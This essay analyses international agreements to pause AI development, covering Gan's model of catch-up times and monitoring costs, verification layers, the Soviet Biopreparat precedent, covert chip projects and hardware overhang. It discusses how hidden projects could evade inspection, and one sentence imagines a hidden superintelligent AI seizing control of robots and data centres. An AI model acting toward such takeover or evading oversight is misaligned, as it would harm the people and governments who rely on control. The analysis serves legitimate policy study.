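Both plans depend on each government having time to respond if the other secretly resumes development. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled how much time they would have and how that would change during a pause. In the main example, the two governments lose their reason to keep the agreement after about a year and a half, even if neither has cheated, because computing power keeps growing.

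### How long a paused leader stays ahead

The model has two countries, a leader and a follower. The follower improves its AI through its own research and by learning from the leader, for example by copying its methods. It learns faster from the leader when it is further behind because there is more to copy. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it catches up, so it has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research.

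Suppose the follower is 29.4 units behind and advances 4.9 units a month, 1 from its own research and 3.9 from copying. The leader's raw lead is six months, the time the follower would need to close the gap at that speed. If the leader halts, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because its copying slows as the gap shrinks. After six months it is still about 9 units behind and advancing by only 2.2 units a month.

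In symbols, G is the gap, a is the follower's own progress per month, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by copying. While the leader stands still, the gap changes at the rate

dG/dt = −a − δG

Starting from a gap of G₀, the gap after t months is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

The raw lead, G₀/(a + δG₀), is calculated as if the follower kept its initial speed. T* is longer than the raw lead whenever the follower copies at all. In the example, δ is 3.9/29.4, or about 0.133, so T* is ln(4.9)/0.133, or 12 months.

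These lengths come from AI Futures Project, which estimates that the United States is 4 to 8 months ahead and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. The estimated lead is plausible. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best downloadable model in October 2026, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. The catch-up time is harder to check because no leader in AI has ever halted development.

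Gan's full model adds computing power that doubles every six months and AI that speeds up research as it improves. With the same lead and catch-up time, copying at first provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress.

### Why the countries would pause together

A leader that pauses alone has to restart within 12 months or lose its lead. Slowing down alone can also make the world less safe. Under one rule that Gan tests, the leader's researchers have to use older models, as they would under the waiting periods Amodei proposed. The rule lowers the risk that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 68 per cent, but raises the global risk from 80 to 87 per cent. It slows the leader most when AI is already very capable, so the follower's less safe AI reaches that level at almost the same time. AI Futures Project proposes that the United States speed up again if China is about to overtake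 it.

A joint pause has no such time limit, as long as both sides comply. If both countries continue safety research, a 12-month joint pause lowers the global risk from 80 to 27 per cent, a 24-month pause to 7 per cent and a 36-month pause to 2.3 per cent. But these figures assume that the first country to build AI better than top experts in every field can end the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, a 24-month joint pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 79 per cent. The starting risk is only an example that AI Futures Project used to explain a proposed regulation.

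### The price of deterrence

Each government can pause or secretly advance. Gan gives a country 1 point for surviving and 4 more for strategic control of AI, which the two countries share equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of survival is 90 per cent if neither advances, 80 per cent if one does and 60 per cent if both do. A country loses 0.8 points for developing AI and 0.2 for pausing.

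| What happens | Payoff to the country | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 |
| It breaks out and the other keeps waiting | 3.2 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 |
| It waits while the other breaks out | 0.6 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.0 each, although they could have had 2.5.

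Monitoring changes this if it can reveal a breakout within the response window, w. If inspectors would discover a continuing breakout at an average rate of m times per month, the chance that they discover it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then restarts its own programme, and the cheating country gets the race payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2. A country has no reason to cheat if

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

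which simplifies to

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or about 0.383/w

At this minimum, inspectors need to catch only 32 per cent of breakouts in time. The other 68 per cent would succeed, so the agreement would give little protection against a government that misjudged the odds or valued winning more. If governments insisted that no more than 10 per cent of breakouts succeed, the same formula would require six times as much monitoring.

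Monitoring costs each country 27 × m. Neither will pay more than it gains from cooperating, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. In general, cooperation is possible only if

ln[(breakout − race)/(cooperation − race)]/w ≤ (cooperation − race)/(cost per unit of monitoring)

where the words stand for the payoffs. In the example, the response window must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. With less time, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than cooperation is worth. Even with more time, both countries might race because each expected the other to.

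### Why time runs out

If the leader can restart immediately, its response window equals the follower's catch-up time. That is 12 months at the start of the pause, well above 6.89 months. Neither country's AI improves during the pause, so the gap between them stays the same.

But both countries keep adding chips, and after two years they have 16 times as much computing power. In the model, four times the computing power makes research twice as fast, so the follower's own research could now advance four times as fast as at the start. Copying does not speed up, so the catch-up time falls by only about half.

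| Months since the pause began | Catch-up time in months | Cost of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but neither government would be willing to pay for them. Inspectors would also have to get faster at discovering a breakout as the pause went on. Ten months would be quick enough at the start but too slow a year later.

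### What would give the agreement more time

Cheaper monitoring helps most. If it costs half as much, cooperation remains possible until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause is left for a breakout to succeed before the scheduled restart. Doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting at all. If the leader needed two months to restart development, cooperation would stop being possible at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

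Shared safety research also makes a joint pause safer and easier to sustain. In the main example, the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. If the agreement makes it do as much safety research as the leader, the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month joint pause falls by about a third. Gan applies the same reduction to the game, which raises the payoff for cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Both governments will then accept a higher cost of monitoring and have less to gain from cheating, so cooperation remains possible until month 25.5. Checking the safety research would add to the cost of monitoring, but the benefit remains as long as the increase is less than 27 per cent.

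The leader can also make itself harder to copy. Halving the rate of copying lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Plan A would make copying easier, because it would publish most research.

### How much depends on the chosen numbers

Gan calls the payoffs illustrative and has no evidence for the values of survival and control, which strongly affect the results. If governments believed the model's own estimate that a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than answer a breakout by racing. The follower would know this, so monitoring could not deter it from breaking out. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be safe enough for the leader's threat to race to become credible, and cooperation would be possible until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 per cent risk, governments gain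 so little from cooperating that they stop paying for monitoring almost at once.

Governments might also fear superintelligence so much that they would not want to win the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes another two-state game, in which the harm from superintelligence can outweigh the benefits of building it first. The same can happen in Gan's formula, where a breakout becomes worse than cooperating if a government puts the risk with only one country advancing above 34 per cent, rather than the example's 20 per cent. If both governments thought so, neither would need monitoring to keep it from cheating. Persuading leaders that the danger is real might therefore do more for an agreement than better inspections.

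The model's monitoring cost of 27 cannot be converted into money. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate of a few billion dollars for the first verification hardware, which is small compared with what AI companies spend on chips. If money were the only concern, monitoring might be cheap enough for a longer agreement. But the model leaves out the risk that inspections can expose a country to attack, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

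### How closely the follower resembles China

In the main example, the follower's own research is as productive as the leader's would be with 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power. That seems low for China, which had about a fifth as much AI supercomputer performance as the United States in the 2025 data from Pilz and colleagues. Gan also models a follower whose own research is 42 per cent as fast as the leader's, equivalent to having about 18 per cent of the leader's computing power. That follower could catch up in 7.6 months at the start, and cooperation would be possible only until month 2.5.

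The gap in computing power may have grown since 2025. Epoch AI found that Huawei's Horinger site had 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest data centre. If China's total were the same share of America's, cooperation would be possible until about month 8. If the two countries had equal computing power, a follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not start unless monitoring were cheaper than in the example.

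Gan assumes that the follower breaks out with its whole research programme, but the follower could probably hide only part of it. If computing power doubles every six months, a hidden programme with a tenth of the follower's computing power would take about 20 months longer to become equally dangerous. The last workable date would move from month 18.9 to about month 39, after the planned end of the pause. This calculation is not in the paper, and it assumes that a small secret team could copy the leader as quickly as a whole industry could.

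The leader might also cheat. The main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond, although the leader's computing power also grows. If a secret advance becomes decisive after the equivalent of 12 months' progress at the leader's original full speed, the last workable date falls from month 18.9 to month 12.4. If it takes the equivalent of 18 months' progress, the date stays at month 18.9.

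### How fast computing power grows

A six-month doubling time is realistic for a leading company but fast for the world. OpenAI's computing power grew at about that rate, or fourfold a year, in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the capacity of newly sold chips had more recently doubled about every nine months.

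The last workable date for an agreement depends on how fast the follower's computing power grows. Gan finds that a three-month doubling would bring that date forward to month 10.9. Refitting the same equations with a nine-month doubling, which the paper does not do, gives about month 27. Export controls that slowed China's growth would therefore help to keep an agreement workable for longer. Growth may also slow without any treaty. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* models a slowdown in which each tenfold increase in a laboratory's computing power adds a year to the time needed for the next expansion.

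### Whether a brief lead would be decisive

In the model, a country counts as having lost its strategic position once its rival overtakes it. But a follower that breaks out of the pause on the first day and overtakes the leader then has nobody to copy. Even if the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader is the first to reach AI better than top experts, at month 39.6, so the follower would have to gain something from its lead before then.

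*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI is improving itself rapidly. The leader could have AI far above human level while its rival's is still roughly at human level, and that advantage might be enough to overcome even nuclear deterrence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) are more doubtful in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that AI that could defeat a country with today's systems might not defeat one whose AI is only slightly behind. New weapons also have to be built in factories, and robotics has progressed slowly. The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model* similarly argues that a lead of a few months gives little military advantage, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Both arguments are weaker for cyberattacks, which need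 no factories and may need few soldiers.

If two countries pause at the same level, either can get ahead immediately by cheating. Whether they can agree at all therefore also depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. In Gan's model, an agreement between equals never works if a lead equal to six months of progress at full speed is decisive. It works until month 12.4 if a decisive lead requires 12 months of such progress, and until month 22.8 if it requires 18. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* says that a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous". If only leads of that size are decisive, an agreement between equals could last at least a year.

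### If the agreement also stopped the growth of computing power

The time to respond shrinks because computing power grows, and Gan takes this growth as given. An agreement could stop both countries from adding chips. The calculations below, which are not in the paper, assume such an agreement and keep the paper's other numbers.

If the follower's computing power stopped growing on the first day, its catch-up time would be about 15 months throughout the pause, up from the original 12, because it would gain no new chips during a breakout either. The follower's own window to respond would stay at 12 months, so monitoring would still reduce each country's payoff by 0.86, well below the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, and nothing in the model would end the agreement.

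But research methods would probably keep improving. Suppose a threefold improvement in efficiency helps a secret programme as much as tripling its computing power. The table shows how long cooperation would then remain possible with a fixed stock of chips.

| Efficiency gain per year | How long cooperation remains possible |
|---|---|
| 3-fold, roughly the recent pace | About 2 years |
| 1.44-fold, a third of that pace | About 7 years |
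| 1.12-fold, a tenth of that pace | About 24 years |
| None | No limit |

Freezing the stock of chips therefore helps little if research continues at its recent pace. A freeze would probably slow research too, because researchers need computing power for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives that growth in the length of tasks AI can complete is proportional to growth in computing power, even after allowing for better algorithms. But its model rules out a runaway improvement in software alone, which is one of the main dangers once AI can do the research itself.

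Stopping chip growth also has drawbacks. Companies could serve many more customers with existing models only by running them more efficiently. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues for adding chips during a slowdown, partly because inspectors can guard chips more easily than ideas. A freeze would, however, prevent chips from accumulating before the pause ends.

Another option is to lower the permitted level of AI as methods improve. *AI breakout time* proposes a limit low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. That margin should leave at least one year even if the estimate is badly wrong. If a better method leaked, governments could restore the margin by deleting the most capable permitted models. This would be unpopular with everyone who used them, and it would work only if no copies survived.

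### What this means for decades

AI Futures Project thinks international agreements could provide years and potentially decades of extra time, far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. Gan does not offer 18.9 months as a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The game covers a single round of decisions, whereas governments that expected many renewals might cooperate for longer to protect the future benefits. False alarms could shorten cooperation.

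Still, an agreement that lasted decades would have to stop most growth in computing power and most research, or else make monitoring much cheaper or more effective every few years. The loss from waiting would probably rise too. Gan sets it at 0.2, but the medical and economic benefits that countries give up would grow with every year of a strict halt. Under the same formulas, if that loss reached about 0.44, neither government would pay for enough monitoring, even with a full 12 months to respond.

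The problem arises sooner under Plan A's five-year pause because the plan lets computing power grow and helps rivals become more alike. Mutually assured compute destruction would return a cheating country's computing power to its original level, but only if its rival detected the breakout in time.

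## A hidden programme under a treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its germ weapons programme. In about 1974 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that developed weapons under the cover of civilian drug and vaccine research. At its peak in the 1980s the whole programme employed perhaps 60,000 people at dozens of sites and turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. Ken Alibek, who ran the factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, said that site alone could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax within a year of an order from Moscow.

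Western governments had suspicions early on. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent American scientists believed them. Western governments learned how big the programme was only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. By then the treaty had been in force for 14 years. President Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

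The convention had no inspectors, and still has none. It did not require members to declare their laboratories, and it allowed defensive work on dangerous germs, which can look much like offensive work. A member that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there, and nobody ever made a formal complaint about its programme. After Pasechnik's defection, the American and British governments raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev in private, partly because they did not want to weaken him or endanger other arms agreements. Russia later agreed to open more sites but never let foreign inspectors into its military ones.

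Many Soviet scientists assumed the Americans were cheating too. Alibek, by then Biopreparat's second-in-command, says he changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found them abandoned. Earlier inspections might therefore have removed part of the motive for the programme.

A covert AI project would be harder to supply than Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret germ weapons programme. Biologists can grow germs in ordinary equipment, while the best AI chips come from a few manufacturers that know who their customers are. But a government with a secret AI project might hope for a decisive advantage within years, whereas the Soviet Union's germ weapons never gave it one over the West.

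### How many chips could go missing

Public information about AI chips is already fairly good. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has located the data centres for only about 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large data centres. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, about 1.1 million are in China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unidentified owners.

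Governments would have more power to search, and AI Futures Project expects them to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. The group's other published figures are consistent with this one when all are expressed as shares of the roughly 200 million H100-equivalents that exist at the start of 2029 in its scenario.

| Estimate | Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of the world's total |
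|---|---|---|
| All the chips that officials miss | 3 million | 1.5% |
| Chips China could divert, high end | 2.8 million | 1.4% |
| Chips China could divert, middle estimate | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| The covert project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Chips China could divert, low end | 200,000 | 0.1% |

The range is an 80 per cent confidence interval for what China could acquire if it started a year before the deal and the United States never got unambiguous evidence. The figure of 98.5 per cent is therefore close to the pessimistic end. The middle estimate leaves out the chance that somebody discovers the chips later, which may be why the scenario's covert project has fewer.

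Astral Codex Ten also applies the 98.5 per cent figure to China's chips alone, which is a much stronger claim. If China owned 15 per cent of the world's computing power, as it did in 2025, it would have 30 million H100-equivalents in 2029. The other 1.5 per cent would then be 450,000, close to the size of the scenario's covert project. But the middle estimate of 1.5 million would be 5 per cent of China's chips, so on that estimate the United States would know the location of only 95 per cent.

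### How long a covert project would need

According to the same account, a covert project with the missing 1.5 per cent would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. AI Futures Project's *Plan A* follow-up post gives a rule that helps to check this: with a tenth of the computing power for research, an intelligence explosion takes about six times as long. If legal developers have R times as many research chips as the covert project, the covert project therefore takes

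6^(log₁₀ R)

times as long as they would.

In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research. The table applies the rule to an explosion that would take legal developers one year. The middle column shows the case where they would need all 100 million research chips, and the last column the case where a single leading company could do it with 20 million. The group did not make these calculations.

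| Hidden H100-equivalents | Compared with 100 million chips | Compared with 20 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 15 years | 4 years |
| 1.5 million | 26 years | 7.5 years |
| 500,000 | 62 years | 18 years |

A time of somewhat more than a decade matches either the largest hidden stock in the middle column or the smallest in the last column. The last column seems more realistic, because rival companies do not pool their chips. On that column's figures, a project with the middle estimate of 1.5 million chips would be dangerous less than eight years into Plan A's deal.

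The rule is uncertain. The group's 80 per cent confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 3.5 to 8 times, which turns the 18 years into a range of 7 to 28. Applying the rule to differences in computing power much larger than tenfold is also a guess. New algorithms would shorten all these times, while worn-out hardware would lengthen them. One reader of the scenario pointed out that chips probably mostly break after about five years of use. If so, a project that could not replace its chips might never finish. The group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that more research could improve the estimates considerably.

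### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that declared computing is what its owner says it is, and that nobody is doing undeclared computing. It proposes six layers of checks, based partly on interviews with 18 experts. The layers are largely independent, so a failure in one need not ruin the others.

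| Layer | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The most exact record of what a chip has done | Unsolved technical problems, and governments may distrust the manufacturer |
| Devices that read the data passing between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, for example for power use, and reruns of declared work | Whether the declared work adds up to the total | Needs separate computers that both sides trust |
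| Whistleblowers | Any kind of violation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Depends on how well people can lie |
| Intelligence services | Any kind of violation, without the host's consent | Hard for other countries to confirm |

The three technical layers monitor chips that inspectors already know about. They can help detect a covert project only indirectly, by confirming that every recorded chip is where it should be and doing what its owner declared. To find a site that appears in no records, governments would rely mainly on the other three layers, which depend on people and spying. Those are also the only layers governments could use soon, since the technical ones still need years of development and testing. The study covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so it does not deal with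 small clusters.

Several imperfect layers can still be strong together. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation in a given year. If they were fully independent, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 88 per cent (1 − 0.7⁶), or 66 per cent for a site that only the last three could reveal. The real chances would be lower because the layers are not fully independent. For example, a government that frightens its staff into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

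Biopreparat's history suggests that 30 per cent a year may be too optimistic for whistleblowers in a closed country. If the Soviet programme employed 30,000 people on average, it accumulated about 450,000 person-years before its first senior defector. At that rate, an AI project with 1,000 staff would have about a 2 per cent chance of a senior defection in ten years. The comparison is rough and somewhat unfair, because many Soviet employees did not know what their work was for and few could travel. A treaty could also encourage people to inform. Scher suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families, as well as financial rewards.

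A covert project would leave other traces even if nobody talked. It would spend heavily on chips and other data-centre components, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that intelligence services look for those purchases. The paper also proposes tracking the hundreds or thousands of people who can build frontier AI or design and make advanced chips. Tracking people will become less useful as AI takes over the research.

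### Leaked algorithms

A covert project can advance a lot without new chips if somebody discovers a better algorithm. If an algorithm cuts the computation needed for a given capability to a tenth, 500,000 chips can do what used to take 5 million.

Research would be open under Plan A, so a covert project would learn of a discovery as soon as everyone else did. AI Futures Project hopes to limit the damage by steering companies towards algorithms that work only at a very large scale. It is unclear whether regulators could do this, and AI Futures Project lists the question among those it wants others to study.

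One reader of the scenario proposed letting Chinese and American officials watch each other's laboratories while keeping the results from the public. Another reader objected that if a laboratory found a way to build superintelligence with few chips, both governments would know the method and either could use it secretly. Secrecy would still keep the method from everyone else for a while, but the agreement would survive only if each government feared superintelligence enough to refuse to build it even while suspecting that the other was doing so.

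A stolen model is a more immediate danger than a published algorithm because the thief does not have to train it. Plan A assumes that within about a year of the deal, governments can become confident that nobody can steal the strongest models. Without that confidence, they would extend the initial halt.

### States outside the agreement

A state that never signed the treaty would not have to hide in the same way. It would be breaking no promise and could refuse inspectors, protect its scientists and spend public money. But it would probably lack chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret factories for frontier chips infeasible today because such factories are so large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years.

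The greater risk may be a partnership between a member and a country outside the agreement. MIRI warns that a member could secretly move its research to such a country, which would combine a major power's money and expertise with a place that inspectors cannot enter. Suspicion alone could do damage, since each member would have to wonder whether the others had made such arrangements.

Small countries also have a legitimate reason to stay out. Monitoring costs money and requires intelligence services that many of them lack, so MIRI wants rich members to bear most of the cost. The burden would be heaviest in the first years, when a few members would have to watch many outsiders.

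### Small groups

Academics, criminals or a sect could also continue AI research without any government's support. Scher expects such groups to progress slowly, if at all, unless they discover an entirely new approach. They might give themselves away, because people who break a ban out of conviction often want to publish. The International Atomic Energy Agency already reads the scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and an AI agency could do the same.

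The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and a great deal of money, but its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. It then made the nerve gas sarin and used it to kill 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Police had received warnings about the sect but acted too late. Lack of skill limited what Aum could do, and an AI model that could do expert research would remove much of that limit for a group in hiding.

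Ordinary police powers would work better here than treaties, since every government would want to stop such a group on its own territory. The difficulty is that police would have far more suspects, because millions of people own a powerful computer, whereas only a few hundred organisations in the world might run a large covert project.

### What governments could do about a breach

The Soviet case shows how tempting it is for governments to do very little about a violation they discover. By 1990 the American and British governments had a credible witness to the largest breach in the history of arms control, but they kept quiet in public. A government that discovered a covert AI project might do the same to protect a trade deal or avoid revealing its spies.

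MIRI's draft agreement provides for inspections within 24 hours, followed by sanctions and, as a last resort, attacks on the hidden project. A country that left the agreement and raced for superintelligence would face the same measures. The other parties could also resume their own AI development, but this works only if they discover the project while there is still time to respond.

Sanctions are slow, and a country that expects a decisive advantage in two years can endure them for that long. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, therefore rely on the threat of sabotage. They argue that any state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect rivals to attack the project, by anything from a covert cyberattack on a training run to a strike on the data centre. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and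 think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they want governments to announce how they would respond to particular acts, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

The threat of sabotage works best against a known project, because a government cannot sabotage a site it has not found. Plan A's mutual destruction of new data centres has the same weakness, because it would leave hidden chips untouched.

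Such threats could also start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the mere pursuit of a decisive weapon might tempt rivals to strike before it was too late. The target might be a nuclear power, and it might not accept that an attack on its territory was limited. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, a country without nuclear weapons. The strikes damaged Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran fired missiles at Israel and the fighting lasted twelve days. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer account for its enriched uranium.

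False alarms make this worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a serious breach occurs in 1 per cent of years, that monitoring catches 70 per cent of breaches, and that it raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other years. Over 1,000 years, there would be 7 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about one alarm in eight would be real. With numbers like these, a government that bombed on the first alarm would usually hit an innocent country. Quick inspections are valuable because they let the government check whether an alarm is real before deciding whether to attack.

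A government that expected sabotage might also speed up its programme. MIRI recognises that a state might rush to build superintelligence if it thought it could finish before anyone stopped it. Rival states, unsure whether they could stop it, might then abandon the agreement and join the race.

### Year 2 and year 30

In the second year of a pause, the main danger would be a rival government. Any chips it had hidden would still work, its researchers would remember their work, and it might have kept copies of models that others believed it had deleted. Inspectors would be new to the job. However, training a dangerous model would still take a great many chips.

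The next table shows how that could change. It assumes that a dangerous model would take 10²⁸ FLOP with the methods known at the signing, though nobody knows the real figure. An H100 at half its peak speed performs about 3 × 10²² operations in a year, so a year-long run would need about 320,000 of them at the start. The columns show three rates of improvement in algorithms: the recent threefold gain per year and two slower rates.

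| Year of the pause | Research at the recent pace | At a third of that pace | At a tenth of that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35,000 H100s | 150,000 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 8,000 | 105,000 |
| 30 | Less than 1 | 5 | 12,000 |

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100s. In the table's example, the necessary cluster would fall below that size after about three years at the recent pace of research, nine years at a third of that pace and 31 years at a tenth. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searching for hidden chips would fail before tracking new chips or monitoring known ones.

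But the search might matter less by then. Chips from before the treaty would have worn out long before year 30, so if officials had tracked every new chip from the first day, a covert project would need newer chips that someone had diverted past the inspectors. A large secret data centre would therefore be most likely early in the pause. Later, the danger would come more from clusters so small that a few stray chips were enough, which many more people could assemble.

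Inspectors' tools could improve too. AI Futures Project is particularly hopeful about reliable lie detectors and AI auditors that can examine a secret site without revealing its secrets. With these, it expects governments to be very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. The history of lie detection is a reason for caution. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their staff, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

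Kokotajlo worries about what 100,000 hidden chips could do in the later years of a halt, in a world without a chip industry. In the comments on AI Futures Project's announcement, he imagines that in 2040 talks about restarting AI development are dragging on without result, while the covert project has made its algorithms 10 or 100 times as efficient and is a few years from automating AI research. The reader who had proposed dismantling the industry thought it more than 70 per cent likely that spies would discover such a project. They added that a secret superintelligence would probably still need factories, robots and more chips before it could defeat anyone, and that other countries would notice them in a world that otherwise had none.

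That protection would be much weaker in year 10 of Plan A. Robots and huge data centres would already be everywhere, so a hidden AI cleverer than all the others would only have to take control of some of them.

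## Lifting a cap after ten or thirty years

A pause can end even if nobody cheats. Governments might decide that AI development is safe enough to continue, let the agreement expire, or abandon it over an unrelated dispute. Companies could then train models with all the chips and methods that had accumulated in the meantime.

### The overhang argument

In 2010 Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg considered a world in which computers were already powerful enough for human-level AI and only the software was missing. Whoever wrote the program could run a great many copies at once. A legally imposed pause could create a similar situation, and the risk of this hardware overhang became a common objection to a pause after the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023.

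Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), written for an online debate about pauses, makes the case roughly like this:

1. A pause stops companies from training better models, but manufacturers keep improving their chips.
2. The same money buys more computation every year, although nobody may use it to train frontier models.
3. When the pause ends, companies can immediately train much larger models than before.
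4. AI becomes more capable so quickly that researchers have little time to correct the faults of one generation before the next arrives.

Belrose thinks that almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from such jumps in capability. If progress is gradual, researchers can use well-tested models to help align slightly better ones. After a jump, a new model might be far more capable than any model they trust.

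The performance per dollar of graphics chips doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued, a dollar would buy 16 times as much performance after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Belrose doubts that lifting a pause gradually would solve the problem, because the computing power that companies are allowed to use would still grow faster than it would have without a pause. Politicians might also end the pause in a hurry if countries outside it were catching up. This point assumes that important countries stay out, so it is weaker against an agreement that includes both the United States and China.

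### What the same money could train

Suppose that on the day of the signing, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $100 million, in line with MIRI's estimate of about a million dollars for 10²⁴. Chip performance per dollar then grows 1.3-fold a year, close to the rate in Belrose's argument. Algorithms become 1.1 times as efficient each year if the agreement's limits on research hold, and 3 times as efficient if they fail. After *t* years, $100 million buys a run equivalent to

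10²⁶ × (1.3 × a)ᵗ FLOP

at the signing, where a is the yearly gain from algorithms.

| Years and research limits | Gain from chips | Gain from algorithms | Combined gain | Equivalent run in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years, limits hold | 14 | 2.6 | 36 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 10 years, limits fail | 14 | 59,000 | 810,000 | 8 × 10³¹ |
| 30 years, limits hold | 2,600 | 17 | 46,000 | 4.6 × 10³⁰ |
| 30 years, limits fail | 2,600 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁴³ |

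Algorithms could hardly keep improving for thirty years at the rate the last row assumes, so that row is not a forecast. But the table shows that research affects the overhang much more than chips do. Over ten years, the choice between the two research rates changes the overhang by a factor of about 23,000, whereas stopping all progress in chips would change it by a factor of 14. Thirty years with working research limits would produce a smaller overhang than ten years without them.

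The 36-fold gain is also smaller than it looks. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the computation used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, that is a total gain of about 12-fold a year. At that pace, a 36-fold gain takes 17 months and a 46,000-fold gain a little over four years. If a ten-year halt ended with a sudden 36-fold jump, researchers would have a difficult few months, but AI would still be more than eight years behind where it would have been without the halt.

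The jump would be smaller under a fixed compute cap than under a full halt, because developers would already have been using better algorithms in their permitted runs. Only the gain from chips would remain when the cap was lifted.

Budgets would probably grow too. A comment on *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an August 2023 reply to the overhang argument, put the overhang at 32,000-fold after three years by multiplying gains of 64-fold from chips, 64-fold from algorithms and 8-fold from bigger budgets. The chip figure assumes three new generations of Nvidia gaming cards in three years, each four times as good as the last, but these generations have come about two years apart. With the yearly rates in the table and the same budget growth, the three-year overhang would be about 23-fold if research limits held and 470-fold if they failed.

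### Whether chips and algorithms would keep improving

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that a pause would reduce demand for almost everything AI progress depends on. Companies would invest less in chip research, factories and software tools, and fewer people would enter the field. After the pause, a shortage of any of these could delay progress for a while.

The fall in demand would depend on what the agreement allowed. If existing models stayed in use, companies would still want chips to run them. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, reports that AI companies want to add computing power faster than their suppliers can provide it. If training stopped, companies now waiting for chips might get them sooner, and factories would stay busy. The 1.3-fold rate also comes mostly from years when graphics chips were sold mainly for video games, so even a large fall in demand from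 AI might only slow chip progress to roughly that rate.

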